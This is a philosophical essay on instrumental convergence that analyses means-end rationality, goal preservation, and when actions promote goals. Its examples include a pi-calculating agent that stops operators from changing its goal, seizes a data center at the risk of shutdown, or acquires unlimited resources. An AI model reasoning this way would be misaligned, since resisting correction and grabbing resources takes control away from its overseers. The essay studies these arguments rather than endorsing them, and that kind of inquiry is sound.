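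A defender of the convergence argument could reply that the pi agent intends to calculate as many digits as possible, rather than just more digits. Then any computer that would certainly raise the total is a necessary means, and the agent can't coherently ignore it. This is a good reply for agents with such demanding ends, but an agent that intends to calculate a billion digits, or just to keep calculating, can coherently ignore most of the world's computers.

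The pi agent may not have an intention of the relevant kind. Someone might believe that she will arrive on time only if she steals her neighbor's car, which she refuses to do, yet think there is a very small chance that she could make it by bicycle. Some philosophers think she can rationally intend to arrive on time. The encyclopedia suggests that it might be better to say that arriving on time can be her goal or aim, but not her intention. If "final goal" means only an aim of this sort, an AI could have one without intending to achieve it, and means-end coherence would not apply.

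Some theories of instrumental rationality cover sufficient means as well as necessary ones. Sergio Tenenbaum holds that it is irrational to pursue an end while knowingly neglecting every sufficient means to it. Brunero thinks there are counterexamples, but even if Tenenbaum is right, the pi agent can satisfy his condition by continuing to calculate on its present machine, since that is sufficient for producing more digits.

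### The narrow and wide readings

Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, describes someone at a fair who intends to ride the rollercoaster and believes that she must stand in line to do so, but doesn't intend to stand in line. She is clearly irrational, but there are two ways to state what rationality requires of her:

- Narrow scope: if she intends to ride and believes that she must stand in line, then rationality requires her to intend to stand in line.
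- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if she intends to ride and believes that she must stand in line, she intends to stand in line.

On the narrow reading, once she intends to go on the ride and believes that she has to stand in line for it, she can comply only by intending to stand in line. On the wide reading, she only has to avoid having that intention and belief without intending to stand in line, so she could also comply by giving up on the ride or dropping the belief.

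The usual objection to the narrow reading is that it makes reasons too easy to create. *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* (Rippon, 2011) calls this the Bootstrapping Problem. If merely intending an end gave you a reason to take the means to it, you could create a reason to drink a glass of petrol, where you had none before, by intending to fill your stomach with any liquid. On the narrow reading, a ruler who intends to stay in power, and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival, would be rationally required to intend the murder, and if people ought to do what rationality requires, he ought to intend it.

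One could weaken the narrow reading so that the ruler has only some reason to intend the murder, and the reasons against it far outweigh that reason. Way objects that the weaker reading no longer explains why incoherence is a mistake. People constantly have some reason to do things they don't do, and that is usually not irrational.

The wide reading avoids the problem because the ruler can comply by giving up power. Rippon explains the logic with an example about a cat. Necessarily, if the cat is on the mat, something is on the mat. But if the cat is on the mat, it doesn't follow that something is necessarily on the mat, since the mat could have been empty. Similarly, the ruler may have a reason to make sure that, if he intends the end, he takes the means. Even if he does intend the end, it doesn't follow that he has a reason to take the means.

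Raz thinks the wide reading still has the bad result that the ruler has a reason to intend the murder. On that reading, the ruler has a reason to do one of several things, such as give up his end or intend the murder. Raz holds that someone with a reason to bring about one thing or another has a reason to bring about each of them, though not a reason to bring about both.

John Broome replies that a hungry man could get rid of his hunger by eating a sandwich or by killing himself, and that his hunger gives him no reason to kill himself. Raz accepts that it does give him a reason. Rippon doesn't want the issue to depend on whose intuitions are better, so he argues that Raz has misunderstood what it means to have a reason to do one thing or another. A familiar example shows how such a misunderstanding could arise. If you ought to post a letter, you ought, in a thin sense, to make it true that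 you post it or burn it, because posting it makes this true. It would be silly to conclude that you have a reason to burn it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes a different objection to the wide reading, which is that it treats all the ways of becoming coherent alike. It seems less rational for the woman at the fair to persuade herself that she doesn't have to stand in line, just so that she can avoid it, than to get in line or go home. And giving up the ride may look like escaping the requirement rather than complying with it, just as a man who resigns from a club no longer owes next year's dues but hasn't paid them.

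Someone who accepts the wide reading can answer part of this by appealing to other requirements. People should base their beliefs on evidence, so if the woman changes her belief for convenience, her mistake is about evidence. The worry about giving up ends is harder to answer, but people do give up ends when they discover what the means would involve, and this is often sensible.

Way himself concedes more, accepting that critics have refuted the standard version of the wide reading, on which people always ought to be coherent. He keeps the idea that the instrumental principle restricts combinations of attitudes, and proposes that rationality requires, very roughly, the attitudes people ought to have relative to their beliefs. On this view, the drinker who mistakes petrol for gin should mix it with tonic relative to her belief, although in fact she shouldn't.

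### When the pi agent needs another computer

Suppose the pi agent intends to reach the ten-trillionth digit this year, and believes it will succeed only if it now intends to get a second computer. This is the most favorable kind of case for the convergence argument. On the narrow reading, rationality requires the agent to intend to get the computer.

On the wide reading, the agent can also comply by checking its calculations and finding that a better algorithm would be enough, or by giving up the target. It could, for example, aim for the five-trillionth digit of pi instead. Means-end coherence does not make getting the computer better than settling for an easier target.

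Instrumentalism doesn't help decide between these options. If no final goal is irrational, the agent makes no mistake in having its goal, but it doesn't follow that giving the goal up would be a mistake. To reach that conclusion, we would need to show that the goal itself gives the agent a reason to keep it.

One might object that the agent can't give up its goal, because its engineers have made the goal permanent. The supplement to the encyclopedia entry discusses a similar problem with the ruler. If he can't change either his intention to stay in power or his belief that this requires the murder, he can be coherent only by intending the murder. If people also ought to take any necessary means to doing what they ought, then even the wide reading implies that he ought to intend it.

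Michael Bratman responds to this by arguing that people have a reason to be coherent because coherence is part of governing oneself. Someone who can't revise an end isn't governing himself with respect to it, so he has no reason to be coherent about it. Bratman admits that an incoherent ruler would still be irrational. Brunero adds that a person might not know that his end was fixed, and might choose the means after careful reflection. This looks like self-governance, so he would again have a reason to be coherent, and therefore a reason to intend the murder.

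We can, however, predict what an agent will do without deciding what the ruler or the pi agent ought to do. If the pi agent can't abandon its target, can't abandon its belief given its evidence, and is reliably coherent, then it will intend to get the computer. This prediction depends mostly on the fixed target, since an equally coherent agent that can revise its plans might do something else.

### Michael Smith's broader account

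Defenders of convergence need an account that also covers means that are helpful but not necessary. Michael Smith proposes one in *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality* (Smith and Harcourt, 2004), and Edward Harcourt criticizes it. Smith treats instrumental rationality as coherence between what an agent desires for its own sake and what it believes about means. He thinks it is a mistake to see instrumental rationality as a condition on choices or intentions. On his account, if the pi agent wants more digits and believes a second computer would help produce them, it should also want that computer, even if it could manage without one.

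This is a fairly pure Humean account of rationality. It starts from desires and beliefs and doesn't require the agent to think its ends are good. It also applies to things the agent can't affect. If a fall in the price of electricity would lead to more digits, a coherent pi agent would want the price to fall, even if it had no influence over the market.

According to Smith, a rational agent's desire for a means combines the strength of its original desire with its credence that the means would work. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose the pi agent desires to reach the ten-trillionth digit this year with a strength of 100, and its credence that it would succeed with a second computer is 0.6. Its derived desire for the computer should then have a strength of 100 × 0.6 = 60. If its credence were 0.2, the strength should be 20. If its credence were 0.6 but it cared half as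 much about the digit, the strength should be 30.

Smith's account can therefore differ from means-end coherence even when a means is necessary. In an example by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, an editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He can't write the review unless he accepts, but he probably won't write it even if he accepts. If he intends to write the review, means-end coherence requires him to intend to accept, give up his intention to write it, or stop believing that he must accept in order to write it. On Smith's account, he should have only a weak desire to accept, because accepting is unlikely to lead to a review.

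On this account, the pi agent has some desire for anything it believes would help. This goes further than saying that computers would be useful to the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent will pursue them, because it could desire a computer and never try to get one.

One reason is that an agent can have rival means to the same end. If the agent has a credence of 0.9 that a better algorithm would get it to the digit, its desire for the algorithm should have a strength of 90, and it will presumably choose the algorithm over the computer. It can't add the two strengths together, because it would then want the means more than the end. Once it has the algorithm, the computer might raise its credence only from 0.9 to 0.92. Philosophers disagree about what it is for something to promote a goal, and whether the desire for the computer should now have a strength of 60 or only 2 depends on the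 answer.

The agent may also have competing desires. Suppose the only spare computer belongs to a hospital that can't operate without it, and the agent's desire for the hospital to keep operating has a strength of 80. Its desire for the computer is still 60, so it leaves the computer where it is. The agent is coherent even though it wants the computer and doesn't take it. An agent that cared only about pi wouldn't have this reason to hold back, but it might still decide that the attempt wasn't worth the risk, as in the earlier break-in example.

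An agent should also check derived desires against the original goal before letting them generate further desires. The encyclopedia gives an example by Ryan Millsap in which Kenny has a reason to bake both a loaf of bread and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf is one way to bake a loaf, but it would leave no flour for the cake. Similarly, the pi agent might want money to buy computers. It could get money by selling its only processor, but a desire to do so would make no sense if it then couldn't calculate anything. An agent that hoards resources and never uses them for its goal isn't following Smith's account correctly.

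It is not entirely clear what a derived desire is. Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, quotes Smith's view that derived desires are "nothing over and above" the original desires and beliefs about means that explain them, provided these are suitably related. Cox's example is Jane, who wants to stay healthy and believes that exercise would help. If she is fully rational, she wants to exercise. On Smith's view, this desire just consists in her wanting health and connecting that with her belief about exercise.

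If Smith is right, saying that the pi agent wants computers adds little to saying that it wants digits, believes that computers would help, and has connected that desire with that belief. Cox argues that one popular argument for this view fails. That argument starts from the claim that a fully rational Jane must want to exercise, and infers that her desire is made up of the attitudes that explain it. If derived desires are separate states instead, they might outlast the beliefs that produced them, and an irrational pi agent could go on wanting computers after learning that they no longer helped.

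Other philosophers, including Wallace, deny that merely desiring an end requires an agent to take the necessary means to it. A former smoker who craves a cigarette makes no mistake if she doesn't go to the shop. Smith could agree, since his account requires only that she have some desire to go, which her desire to stay healthy may outweigh. But this makes it even clearer that we can't predict what an agent will pursue from his account alone.

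Harcourt makes the more basic criticism that Smith's case for calling such agents incoherent relies on a false assumption, namely that if I desire something, I desire every property I know it to have. A woman may want a particular house and know that it is next to a railway, without wanting to live next to a railway. Similarly, the pi agent could want a future with more digits, and know that this future would contain more computers, without wanting the computers. Harcourt allows that there might be some other reason to call this pattern irrational, but he thinks there is none in certain cases where agents desire what they know to be impossible for them.

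### Is there any reason to be coherent?

Niko Kolodny has asked what reason people have to be coherent. As Way reports the debate, one answer is that coherence helps people achieve other things they ought to achieve. But coherence can also help a murderer do something he ought not to do. Another answer is that nobody could have intentions without being disposed to be coherent. Even if this is true, it doesn't give anyone a reason to be coherent on every occasion, because people can slip occasionally and still have intentions. Kolodny found it "outlandish" to rank "psychic tidiness" with pleasure, friendship and knowledge as something worth having for its own sake.

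Kolodny thinks the requirement only seems to have authority over us because someone who points out our incoherence draws attention to something we already believe we have reason to do. The encyclopedia objects with the example of a woman who knows she ought to give up her intention to kill her boss, but instead forms an intention to poison the office coffee, which she believes is necessary for killing him. She has acted against her own judgment, but she still seems to have satisfied some requirement by becoming coherent.

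Raz compares coherence with good eyesight. An incoherent person isn't functioning well, but it doesn't follow that she always has a reason to be coherent. If she couldn't get rid of an intention to kill her boss, there would be nothing good about her carrying it out coherently. Bratman's appeal to self-governance is meant to supply a reason that applies in each case, at least when people can revise their ends.

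According to Brunero, means-end incoherence is a fault because it leaves an agent with attitudes that can't all succeed together. Suppose the pi agent intends to reach the ten-trillionth digit, believes that it will do so only if it intends to get another computer, and doesn't intend to get one. Then either its belief is false or its intention will fail, whether or not it has any reason to care.

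We can predict what agents will do without settling this dispute. In *Motivation to the Means*, Finlay argues that the desire for an end is enough to explain the motivation to take the means. Rationalists such as Thomas Nagel and Korsgaard think the explanation must also include a response to norms of reason that don't depend on desire. Finlay replies that desiring something already involves some motivation to make it happen. If he is right, an agent that desires digits will tend to do what it thinks would produce them, whether or not any norm requires it to.

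We would still need to know how reliably a particular machine is coherent, and whether it usually takes the necessary means or gives up or scales back the end when an end turns out to require a lot of resources. Developers have an obvious reason to want coherent machines, but a machine that drops every difficult task is also coherent. Developers who reward only finished tasks would probably favor a machine that gets the second computer over one that settles for fewer digits. That preference would come from how they train the machine, and developers who rewarded it for staying within a fixed resource limit might produce an equally coherent machine that doesn't get the second computer.

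## Does instrumental rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

It is instrumentally irrational for an agent to neglect a goal it still intends to achieve, but it isn't clearly irrational for the agent to give the goal up. The pi agent has a use for other subgoals, such as getting computers and electricity, only as long as it wants digits of pi, so if it could rationally stop wanting digits, it could rationally stop pursuing those subgoals too.

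### Bostrom's argument and its exceptions

Bostrom thinks the pi agent has a reason to stop programmers from rewriting its goal, because it will do more to achieve that goal later if it still has it. This reasoning applies only to final goals. An intelligent agent changes its subgoals all the time as it learns more, so the pi agent should drop its plan to buy a second computer if it finds an algorithm that makes one unnecessary. An agent might also restate a final goal when its understanding of the world changes. For example, an agent that wants to protect a lake might restate that goal in terms of water molecules after learning some chemistry, but its goal would still be to protect the lake.

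Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal. One is social signaling, as with the agent that adopts a goal of keeping its promises. Another is when others have preferences about the agent's goals. If a donor offered the pi agent a data center on condition that it also came to care about poetry, accepting might let it compute more digits. A third is when the agent has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that acts from compassion.

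The last situation involves the resources needed to store a goal. Suppose part of the pi agent's goal covers what to do if it meets another machine that calculates pi, and storing this part reduces the agent's output by 1,000 digits a year. If the chance of such a meeting is one in a million each year, and this part of the goal would then gain the agent a million digits, it gains the agent an average of only one digit a year, so the agent does better to delete it.

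In all four situations, the agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it already has. These situations are exceptions to the rule that agents keep their goals, but they rest on the same reasoning Bostrom uses to support the rule.

People often seem happy to let their final goals drift. Bostrom suggests that this may be because they don't know exactly what their goals are, and want to be able to correct their beliefs about them. But he accepts that people sometimes change the goals themselves. Someone who decides to have a child may not like children much, yet predict that she will come to value the child for its own sake. Perhaps she already has a final goal of becoming a person who cares about someone else in this way, or of living as a parent, and that goal may require the change. This may be true of many parents, but we could tell a similar story about almost any change of goal,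 so the story is weak evidence that people judge such changes by the goals they already have.

### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. A woman who wants to count the grains of sand on a beach and buys a good magnifying glass is means-rational. If she asks whether counting sand is worth doing, and stops because she finds no reason for it, she is exercising ends-rationality.

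Southan and colleagues think that defenders of instrumental convergence can appeal only to means-rationality. The convergence thesis is meant to cover superintelligent agents with very strange goals, and its defenders usually combine it with the orthogonality thesis, so they can't assume that a superintelligence would choose its final goals for good reasons. That assumption wouldn't show that an agent would keep its goals anyway, because an agent whose goal was to calculate pi might examine that goal, find no reason to pursue it, and stop.

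The argument about timing has four premises:

1. An agent is means-irrational only if, at some time, it fails to take a required means to a goal it has at that time.
2. Until it abandons a goal, an agent can take every other means that the goal requires.
3. Once it has abandoned the goal, nothing it neglects is a means to a goal it has.
4. Abandoning the goal isn't itself a failure to take a required means to a goal it has.

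If all four are true, an agent can abandon a goal without being means-irrational at any time. The first premise fits the usual understanding of means-end coherence, which is about the attitudes an agent has at a single moment. The third is also plausible, since someone who has given up the piano makes no mistake by not practicing. Most of the dispute is about the fourth.

In the cake example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she considers whether to keep this goal and decides to abandon it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake, and she declines. She doesn't turn down any cake on Monday, because nobody offers her any, and by the time she declines it on Tuesday she no longer has the goal of eating it.

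A critic could restate Ronya's goal as minimizing the number of times someone offers her cake and she doesn't eat it. On Monday night, she can foresee no failures if she keeps the goal and one if she abandons it, so she should keep it. Southan replies that there are no failures either way, because declining the cake on Tuesday is a failure only by the standard of a goal she no longer has.

Southan concedes that cake isn't the best example. One problem is that people often want cake only if they will still want it when it arrives. If Ronya's goal is conditional in this way, she loses nothing by abandoning it. But a mother wants her children to be safe whether or not she will still care about them later. She would be horrified to learn that she was going to stop caring, because her children might then come to harm. The pi agent's goal is more like the mother's if it wants digits calculated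 whether or not it will still want them later.

### Marian and the button

In another example, Marian's goal is to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that if she doesn't press a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish the wall. She paints all day but doesn't press the button. On the second day, she no longer wants to paint the wall, so she stops.

The obvious objection is that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still has the goal then, and she knows that she won't achieve it unless she presses the button. It doesn't matter that she has a different attitude the next morning.

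Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to make sure that it will later lack the means it needs. If Marian threw away her only brush on the first evening while still planning to finish the wall, she would be making a mistake. But they make an exception when the means the agent gives up is the goal itself. Marian won't have failed to paint the wall until the second day, and by then painting it isn't her goal. So she never fails to achieve a goal she has at the time.

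This reply doesn't answer the objection, because failing to achieve a goal is different from being irrational in pursuing it. An archer can aim well and miss because of a gust of wind, and a student can pass without studying because the examiner loses the papers. Marian is irrational because she neglects a means she believes is necessary for something she still intends to do, and she neglects it before the wall goes unfinished.

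The reply would also excuse some irrational behavior. Suppose a man intends his house to go to his niece after his death. He knows this will happen only if he signs a will, and he never gets around to signing one. His plan fails when he is dead and no longer has any goals, so he never fails to achieve a goal he still has. But he was still irrational not to sign. Southan and colleagues could say that their exception doesn't apply to him, because the means he neglected was signing a will rather than keeping his goal. They would then need a different reason for the exception, since the reason they give applies to him too.

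The argument works better if Marian changes her mind. Suppose she looks at the button, realizes she no longer cares what color the wall is, and goes home. She no longer has the goal when she leaves the button alone, so she isn't neglecting a means to anything she intends. On the wide reading of means-end coherence, dropping an end is one way to comply. Marian may therefore give up on the wall, but she may not keep intending to paint it while knowingly letting that intention lapse.

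When operators plan to change the pi agent's goal tomorrow, the agent is in the same position as Marian while she still wants a blue wall. Suppose it intends to reach the ten-trillionth digit and believes it will do so only if it now intends to stop them. Means-end coherence permits it to stop them or to give up the target today, but not to keep the target and let them go ahead. An agent that cares only about digits has no motive to give up, though, since it would probably calculate fewer digits if it gave up today than if it lost its goal tomorrow. People who abandon a project usually do so because it interferes with something else they care about.

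A requirement to keep one's goals might apply to a period of time rather than a single moment. Sergio Tenenbaum develops a theory of this kind of requirement in *Rational Powers in Action III*. He points out that baking a cake takes time, and that not everything the baker does in the meantime is a means to the cake. On his theory, an agent can be rational at each moment in a period without being rational over the whole period. For example, a novelist might have a good enough reason to take each day off, and still be irrational over a year in which she meant to write a book and wrote nothing. If this is right, the first premise of the timing argument is false. But the theory doesn't show that an agent must keep its goals, because a baker who decides halfway through that she doesn't want a cake is no longer trying to bake one.

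Bratman thinks plans should also be fairly stable over time. This requirement might count against abandoning a goal for no reason. However, it would be a further requirement on agents that make plans, and Bostrom's argument was supposed to need only the fact that keeping a goal helps an agent achieve it.

### Why Gandhi would refuse

Some people find it obvious that a rational agent would protect its final goals because they think of goals that people care about deeply. Gandhi, for example, would surely have refused to become someone who wanted to commit murder. Southan and his co-authors can accept this and say that, if Gandhi believed murder was wrong, his reason not to become a murderer was a moral one. Defenders of the convergence thesis can't rely on moral reasons, because the thesis isn't supposed to assume that there are moral truths.

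Well-being could also explain why people hold on to certain goals. Southan imagines the last human on earth, who aims to keep his values consistent, then abandons that goal and adopts inconsistent values. If consistency was good for him, he has made his own life worse. That is a mistake about his own interests, but Southan denies that it is an instrumental mistake. A superintelligence might have no well-being, in which case it couldn't make itself worse off by changing its goals.

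These explanations weaken the support that the Gandhi example gives to Bostrom, but they don't replace his explanation. Gandhi also wanted people not to be murdered, and he could foresee that more people would be murdered if he became a murderer, so he had an instrumental reason to refuse. He could have this reason by caring whether people are murdered, without thinking that his goal was worth keeping just because it was his final goal.

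Critics also object that a goal an agent could drop so easily would hardly be a goal. If an employee tells her boss that her goal is to finish a report, but she has no desire to finish it, she is misleading him. On this view, having a goal partly means being disposed to choose whatever seems likely to achieve it. An agent with this disposition won't choose to abandon the goal, since that would make failure more likely. Southan defines a goal more broadly, as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and he warns against assuming that a superintelligence would care about its goals as people do.

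The critics explain well why an agent wouldn't choose to abandon its goal for no benefit. But an agent can lose a disposition without choosing to. People fall out of love, and a fault or a new round of training might leave the pi agent with no interest in pi. The agent would have done nothing irrational, and it would have no instrumental reason to try to regain the goal.

### Paperclips today, cakes tomorrow

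The mathematical version of the dispute is about which goal an agent uses to judge the future. Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents that can change their own utility functions, the rules that assign a value to each outcome. They conclude that an agent will resist harmful changes if it judges the future by its present utility function and foresees how a change would affect what it does. An agent they call "hedonistic", which judges each moment by the utility function it will have then, may instead change its goal.

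Suppose an agent wants paperclips and will make 10 of them today. Tonight it can keep its goal and make 10 more tomorrow, or switch to wanting cakes and make 10 cakes tomorrow. Each paperclip is worth 1 and each cake is worth 0 under the paperclip goal, and these values are reversed under the cake goal.

Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be what the agent makes on each day, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ its utility functions on those days. An agent that judges everything by its present function adds up *u*₁(*x*₁) + *u*₁(*x*₂). The total is 20 if it keeps its goal and 10 if it changes it, because the cakes have no value under its present function. An agent that judges each day by that day's function adds up *u*₁(*x*₁) + *u*₂(*x*₂), which comes to 20 either way.

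The table adds two other agents that would be indifferent. One considers only today. The other judges by its present goal but doesn't realize that changing the goal would change what it makes.

| How the agent judges | Keep the goal | Change the goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By today's goal, expecting cakes if it changes | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 | Keeps the goal |
| Each day by that day's goal | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 | Indifferent |
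| By today's output alone | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
| By today's goal, expecting paperclips either way | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 | Indifferent |

The agent that judges each day by that day's goal is indifferent only because cakes are as easy to make as paperclips. If it could make 12 cakes tomorrow, changing its goal would score 22, and it would prefer to change. It would prefer even more strongly to adopt a goal that would be satisfied whatever happened. If it ran a factory, it might adopt the goal of leaving the machines switched off.

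Several readers have objected that the timing problem applies only to agents that are extremely short-sighted or that judge the future by their future goals. Southan denies assuming either. He suggests that an agent could judge the future by its present goal but also take into account that it won't have that goal later. It might then treat the goal's failure as irrelevant in any future in which it no longer has the goal. He adds that he is claiming only that abandoning a goal leaves no goal unsatisfied, not that it satisfies one.

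An agent can coherently judge the future by counting only what happens while it has the relevant goal, but whether this gives it a reason to keep the goal depends on what the goal is. Suppose the agent wants only to avoid failing to make paperclips, and counts a failure only if it has that goal at the time. It expects no failures whether it keeps the goal or drops it, so it is indifferent. Now suppose it wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and counts only those it makes while it has the goal. It will count 20 if it keeps the goal for both days and 10 if it drops it tonight, so it should keep it. Many of the standard examples, including the agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible, are about getting more of something rather than avoiding failures.

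An agent that looks ahead and judges everything by its present goal may still accept some changes to that goal. Suppose its goal is to make paperclips without killing anyone, and it predicts that it will have no way to make more paperclips tomorrow by killing people. It could drop the part about killing tonight, do the same things tomorrow, and lose nothing by its present goal. If that part took up any memory, Bostrom's point about storage would even give the agent a reason to delete it. Deleting it would be safe only if the prediction was right and someone restored the part before the day after tomorrow. An agent that planned further ahead would have more reason to keep it.

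Expected utility theory supports a stronger conclusion for Bostrom than means-end coherence does. If a rational agent must choose the option with the highest expected utility by its present function, then the agent that can score 20 by keeping its goal or 10 by changing it must keep it. Gallow's models, which also use decision theory, show a bias toward keeping one's desires even when those desires are random. But the agent that judges each day by that day's goal can also maximize expected utility. In effect, today it wants its goals to be achieved, whatever they turn out to be. It is willing to swap paperclips for cakes, but it might resist a change that made it stop caring whether its goals were achieved. We can use decision theory to work out what each of these agents should choose, but not to predict which of them engineers will build.

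### From rationality to design

In their abstract, Southan and colleagues describe the view they reject as the claim that a rational agent "will tend to preserve its goals" because this makes it better at achieving them. Rational agents could have this tendency even if abandoning a goal were never irrational. Someone who prefers coffee can order tea without being irrational, but people who prefer coffee usually order coffee. Southan accepts that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually instrumentally rational. He says the paper doesn't predict that AI systems will change their goals.

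The timing argument does show that means-end coherence permits an agent to give up a final goal. But Marian's case shows that an agent violates means-end coherence if it still intends to achieve the goal and knowingly neglects to protect it. To predict that a machine will guard its goal, we also have to know whether it can give the goal up and whether it judges a change of goal by what it wants now.

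We have some reason to expect engineers to build machines that judge outcomes by their current goals. People roughly do this, and developers don't have a good plan for making very useful AI systems that don't. A machine that judged each day by that day's goal would have an incentive to swap a difficult task for an easy one, which would make it a poor worker. Researchers have also tried to describe mathematically an agent that is indifferent to whether anyone changes its goals or shuts it down, but they haven't yet found a satisfactory description.

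Southan finds this kind of argument plausible, but points out that it covers fewer agents and needs more assumptions than Omohundro and Bostrom might like. The convergence thesis was supposed to apply to almost any superintelligence, including one very different from people and today's AI systems. An argument based on how engineers are likely to build machines provides little evidence about a machine that somebody builds in an unexpected way. If engineers wrote a goal into a machine so that nothing could change it, that wouldn't support the thesis either, because the machine would keep its goal only for lack of a choice.

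## When does an action promote a goal?

Suppose the pi agent keeps its goal. Whether a second computer would promote that goal, meaning help it along, depends on what else the agent could do. This is why Michael Smith's account left open whether an agent that already had a better algorithm should want the computer with a strength of 60 or only 2.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), argues that the whole convergence argument has this gap. He reconstructs it roughly as follows:

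1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Almost whatever a superintelligent agent's goals are, acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes them.
3. So, almost whatever its goals are, a superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

The argument is valid, and few philosophers would deny that instrumental reasons depend on promotion. You have an instrumental reason to put up your umbrella if doing so will help you stay dry, but not if the umbrella is full of holes or you want to get wet. People who reject the desire-based theory of reasons can agree, since they can say there are also reasons of other kinds.

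Philosophers have often argued that everyone has a reason to do certain things, whatever their goals. John Rawls, for example, thought any reasonable person would want certain "primary goods", whatever their idea of a good life. As Sharadin points out, these arguments usually have cheerful conclusions, such as that people have reason to cooperate, but Bostrom's conclusion is much more alarming.

Sharadin grants that the premise about resources is intuitive. An agent with spare energy can sell it and spend the money on almost anything. But he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on intuition. If nearly every superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire resources without limit, then perhaps nobody should build one, or only governments should.

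His premise is stronger than Bostrom's official thesis. Bostrom says that *having* certain things would help with a wide range of goals, while the premise is that *acting to acquire* them would help with almost any goal. This reading is defensible, because Bostrom also writes that an agent would often have a reason to act to acquire unlimited resources. But that passage is about agents that always have a use for more computers, such as one whose goal is to calculate pi.

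### More probable than what?

On a probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more probable than some baseline. In symbols, doing φ promotes a goal G if pr(G | φ) > B, where pr(G | φ) is the probability that the agent will achieve G if it does φ, and B is the baseline. Bostrom seems to have something like this in mind when he writes about increasing an agent's chances of success.

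Suppose the pi agent wants to reach the ten-trillionth digit this year. With its present machine, it has a 0.3 probability of succeeding. Renting a second computer would raise this to 0.9. The agent could also seize a data center, which would give it more than enough computing power, but there is a 0.4 probability that the operators would catch it and shut it down, so its probability of success would be 0.6. Would seizing the data center promote its goal?

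Mark Schroeder's baseline is the probability of success if the agent does nothing. An idle pi agent won't reach any more digits, so its baseline is 0, and seizing the data center promotes its goal. But Behrends and DiPaolo (2011), in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*, object that doing nothing is sometimes the best way to get what you want. They imagine a case in which Austin will get what he wants only if he does nothing. He clearly has a reason to do nothing, but doing nothing can't raise his probability of success above Schroeder's baseline.

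Stephen Finlay's baseline is instead the probability of success if the agent doesn't perform the action. If the pi agent would have rented a computer had it not seized the data center, the baseline is 0.9, and seizing the data center doesn't promote its goal. In the standard counterexample to this view, Debbie has three buttons in front of her. Buttons A and B would each guarantee that she gets what she wants, and button C would guarantee that she doesn't. She pushes A, but if she hadn't, she would have pushed B. She would have succeeded either way, so Finlay's account implies that pushing A didn't promote her desire, even though it got her what she wanted.

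One could reply that Debbie would have lost nothing by not pushing button A. Behrends and DiPaolo respond that she has more reason to push A than to push C, so she must have some reason to push A. But Eden Lin denies that Debbie promotes her desire, and Fischer, in *On Promoting the Dead Certain* (2017), also defends a probabilistic account against cases in which success is already certain.

Lin's own proposal is that an action promotes a desire if it causes the probability of success to be higher after the action than it was before. Sharadin and Dellsén, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit* (2019), object to this with the example of Bertie, who wants to finish a marathon. He has a 0.88 probability of training regularly, a 0.1 probability of training sporadically and a 0.02 probability of not training. His chances of finishing would be 0.95, 0.2 and 0.001 respectively. Before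 he starts, the probability that he will finish is therefore

0.88 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.856.

If he trains sporadically, his probability of finishing falls to 0.2, so on Lin's account sporadic training sets back his desire to finish. Yet training sporadically makes him 200 times as likely to finish as not training at all. It seems odd to say that he has no reason to train sporadically just because he was probably going to do something better. Lin recognizes that his account has such results and accepts them.

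D. Justin Coates tries to protect the before-and-after comparison by leaving out facts about what else would happen. On his view, a fair die has an intrinsic probability of one in six of landing on 3, even if someone is standing by to make sure it does. Similarly, the intrinsic probability that Debbie's desire is satisfied is less than 1, even though she was always going to push A or B. Sharadin (2014), in *Problems for pure probabilism about promotion (and a disjunctive alternative)*, replies that this doesn't help with impossible goals, since no action can raise their probability above 0.

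The choice of baseline makes a big difference in the case of the pi agent. Suppose that, before it acts, there is a 0.8 probability that it will rent a computer, a 0.1 probability that it will seize the data center and a 0.1 probability that it will carry on as it is. Its initial probability of success is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.81.

| Baseline | Probability of reaching the digit | Does seizing the data center (0.6) promote the goal? |
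|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | 0 | Yes |
| The agent does what it would otherwise do, which is rent | 0.9 | No |
| The moment before the agent acts | 0.81 | No |

### Comparing one action with another

Sharadin and Dellsén propose that an action promotes a goal only in contrast with some other action, and they think the search for a single baseline is a mistake. On the probabilistic version of this view, doing φ rather than ψ promotes G if pr(G | φ) > pr(G | ψ). Pushing button A promotes Debbie's desire in contrast with pushing C, but not in contrast with pushing B. Similarly, sporadic training promotes Bertie's desire in contrast with no training, but not in contrast with regular training. When people say only that an action promotes a goal, the context usually makes clear which alternative they mean.

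This also explains why the pi agent's desire for a second computer could have a strength of either 60 or 2. If the agent has no chance without help, getting the computer rather than nothing raises its probability of success by 0.6. Getting the computer as well as the algorithm, rather than the algorithm alone, raises it by 0.02. Multiplying each difference by 100, the strength of its desire to reach the digit, gives 60 and 2. Both numbers are correct, but the first is for an agent that would otherwise have nothing and the second is for one that would otherwise have the algorithm.

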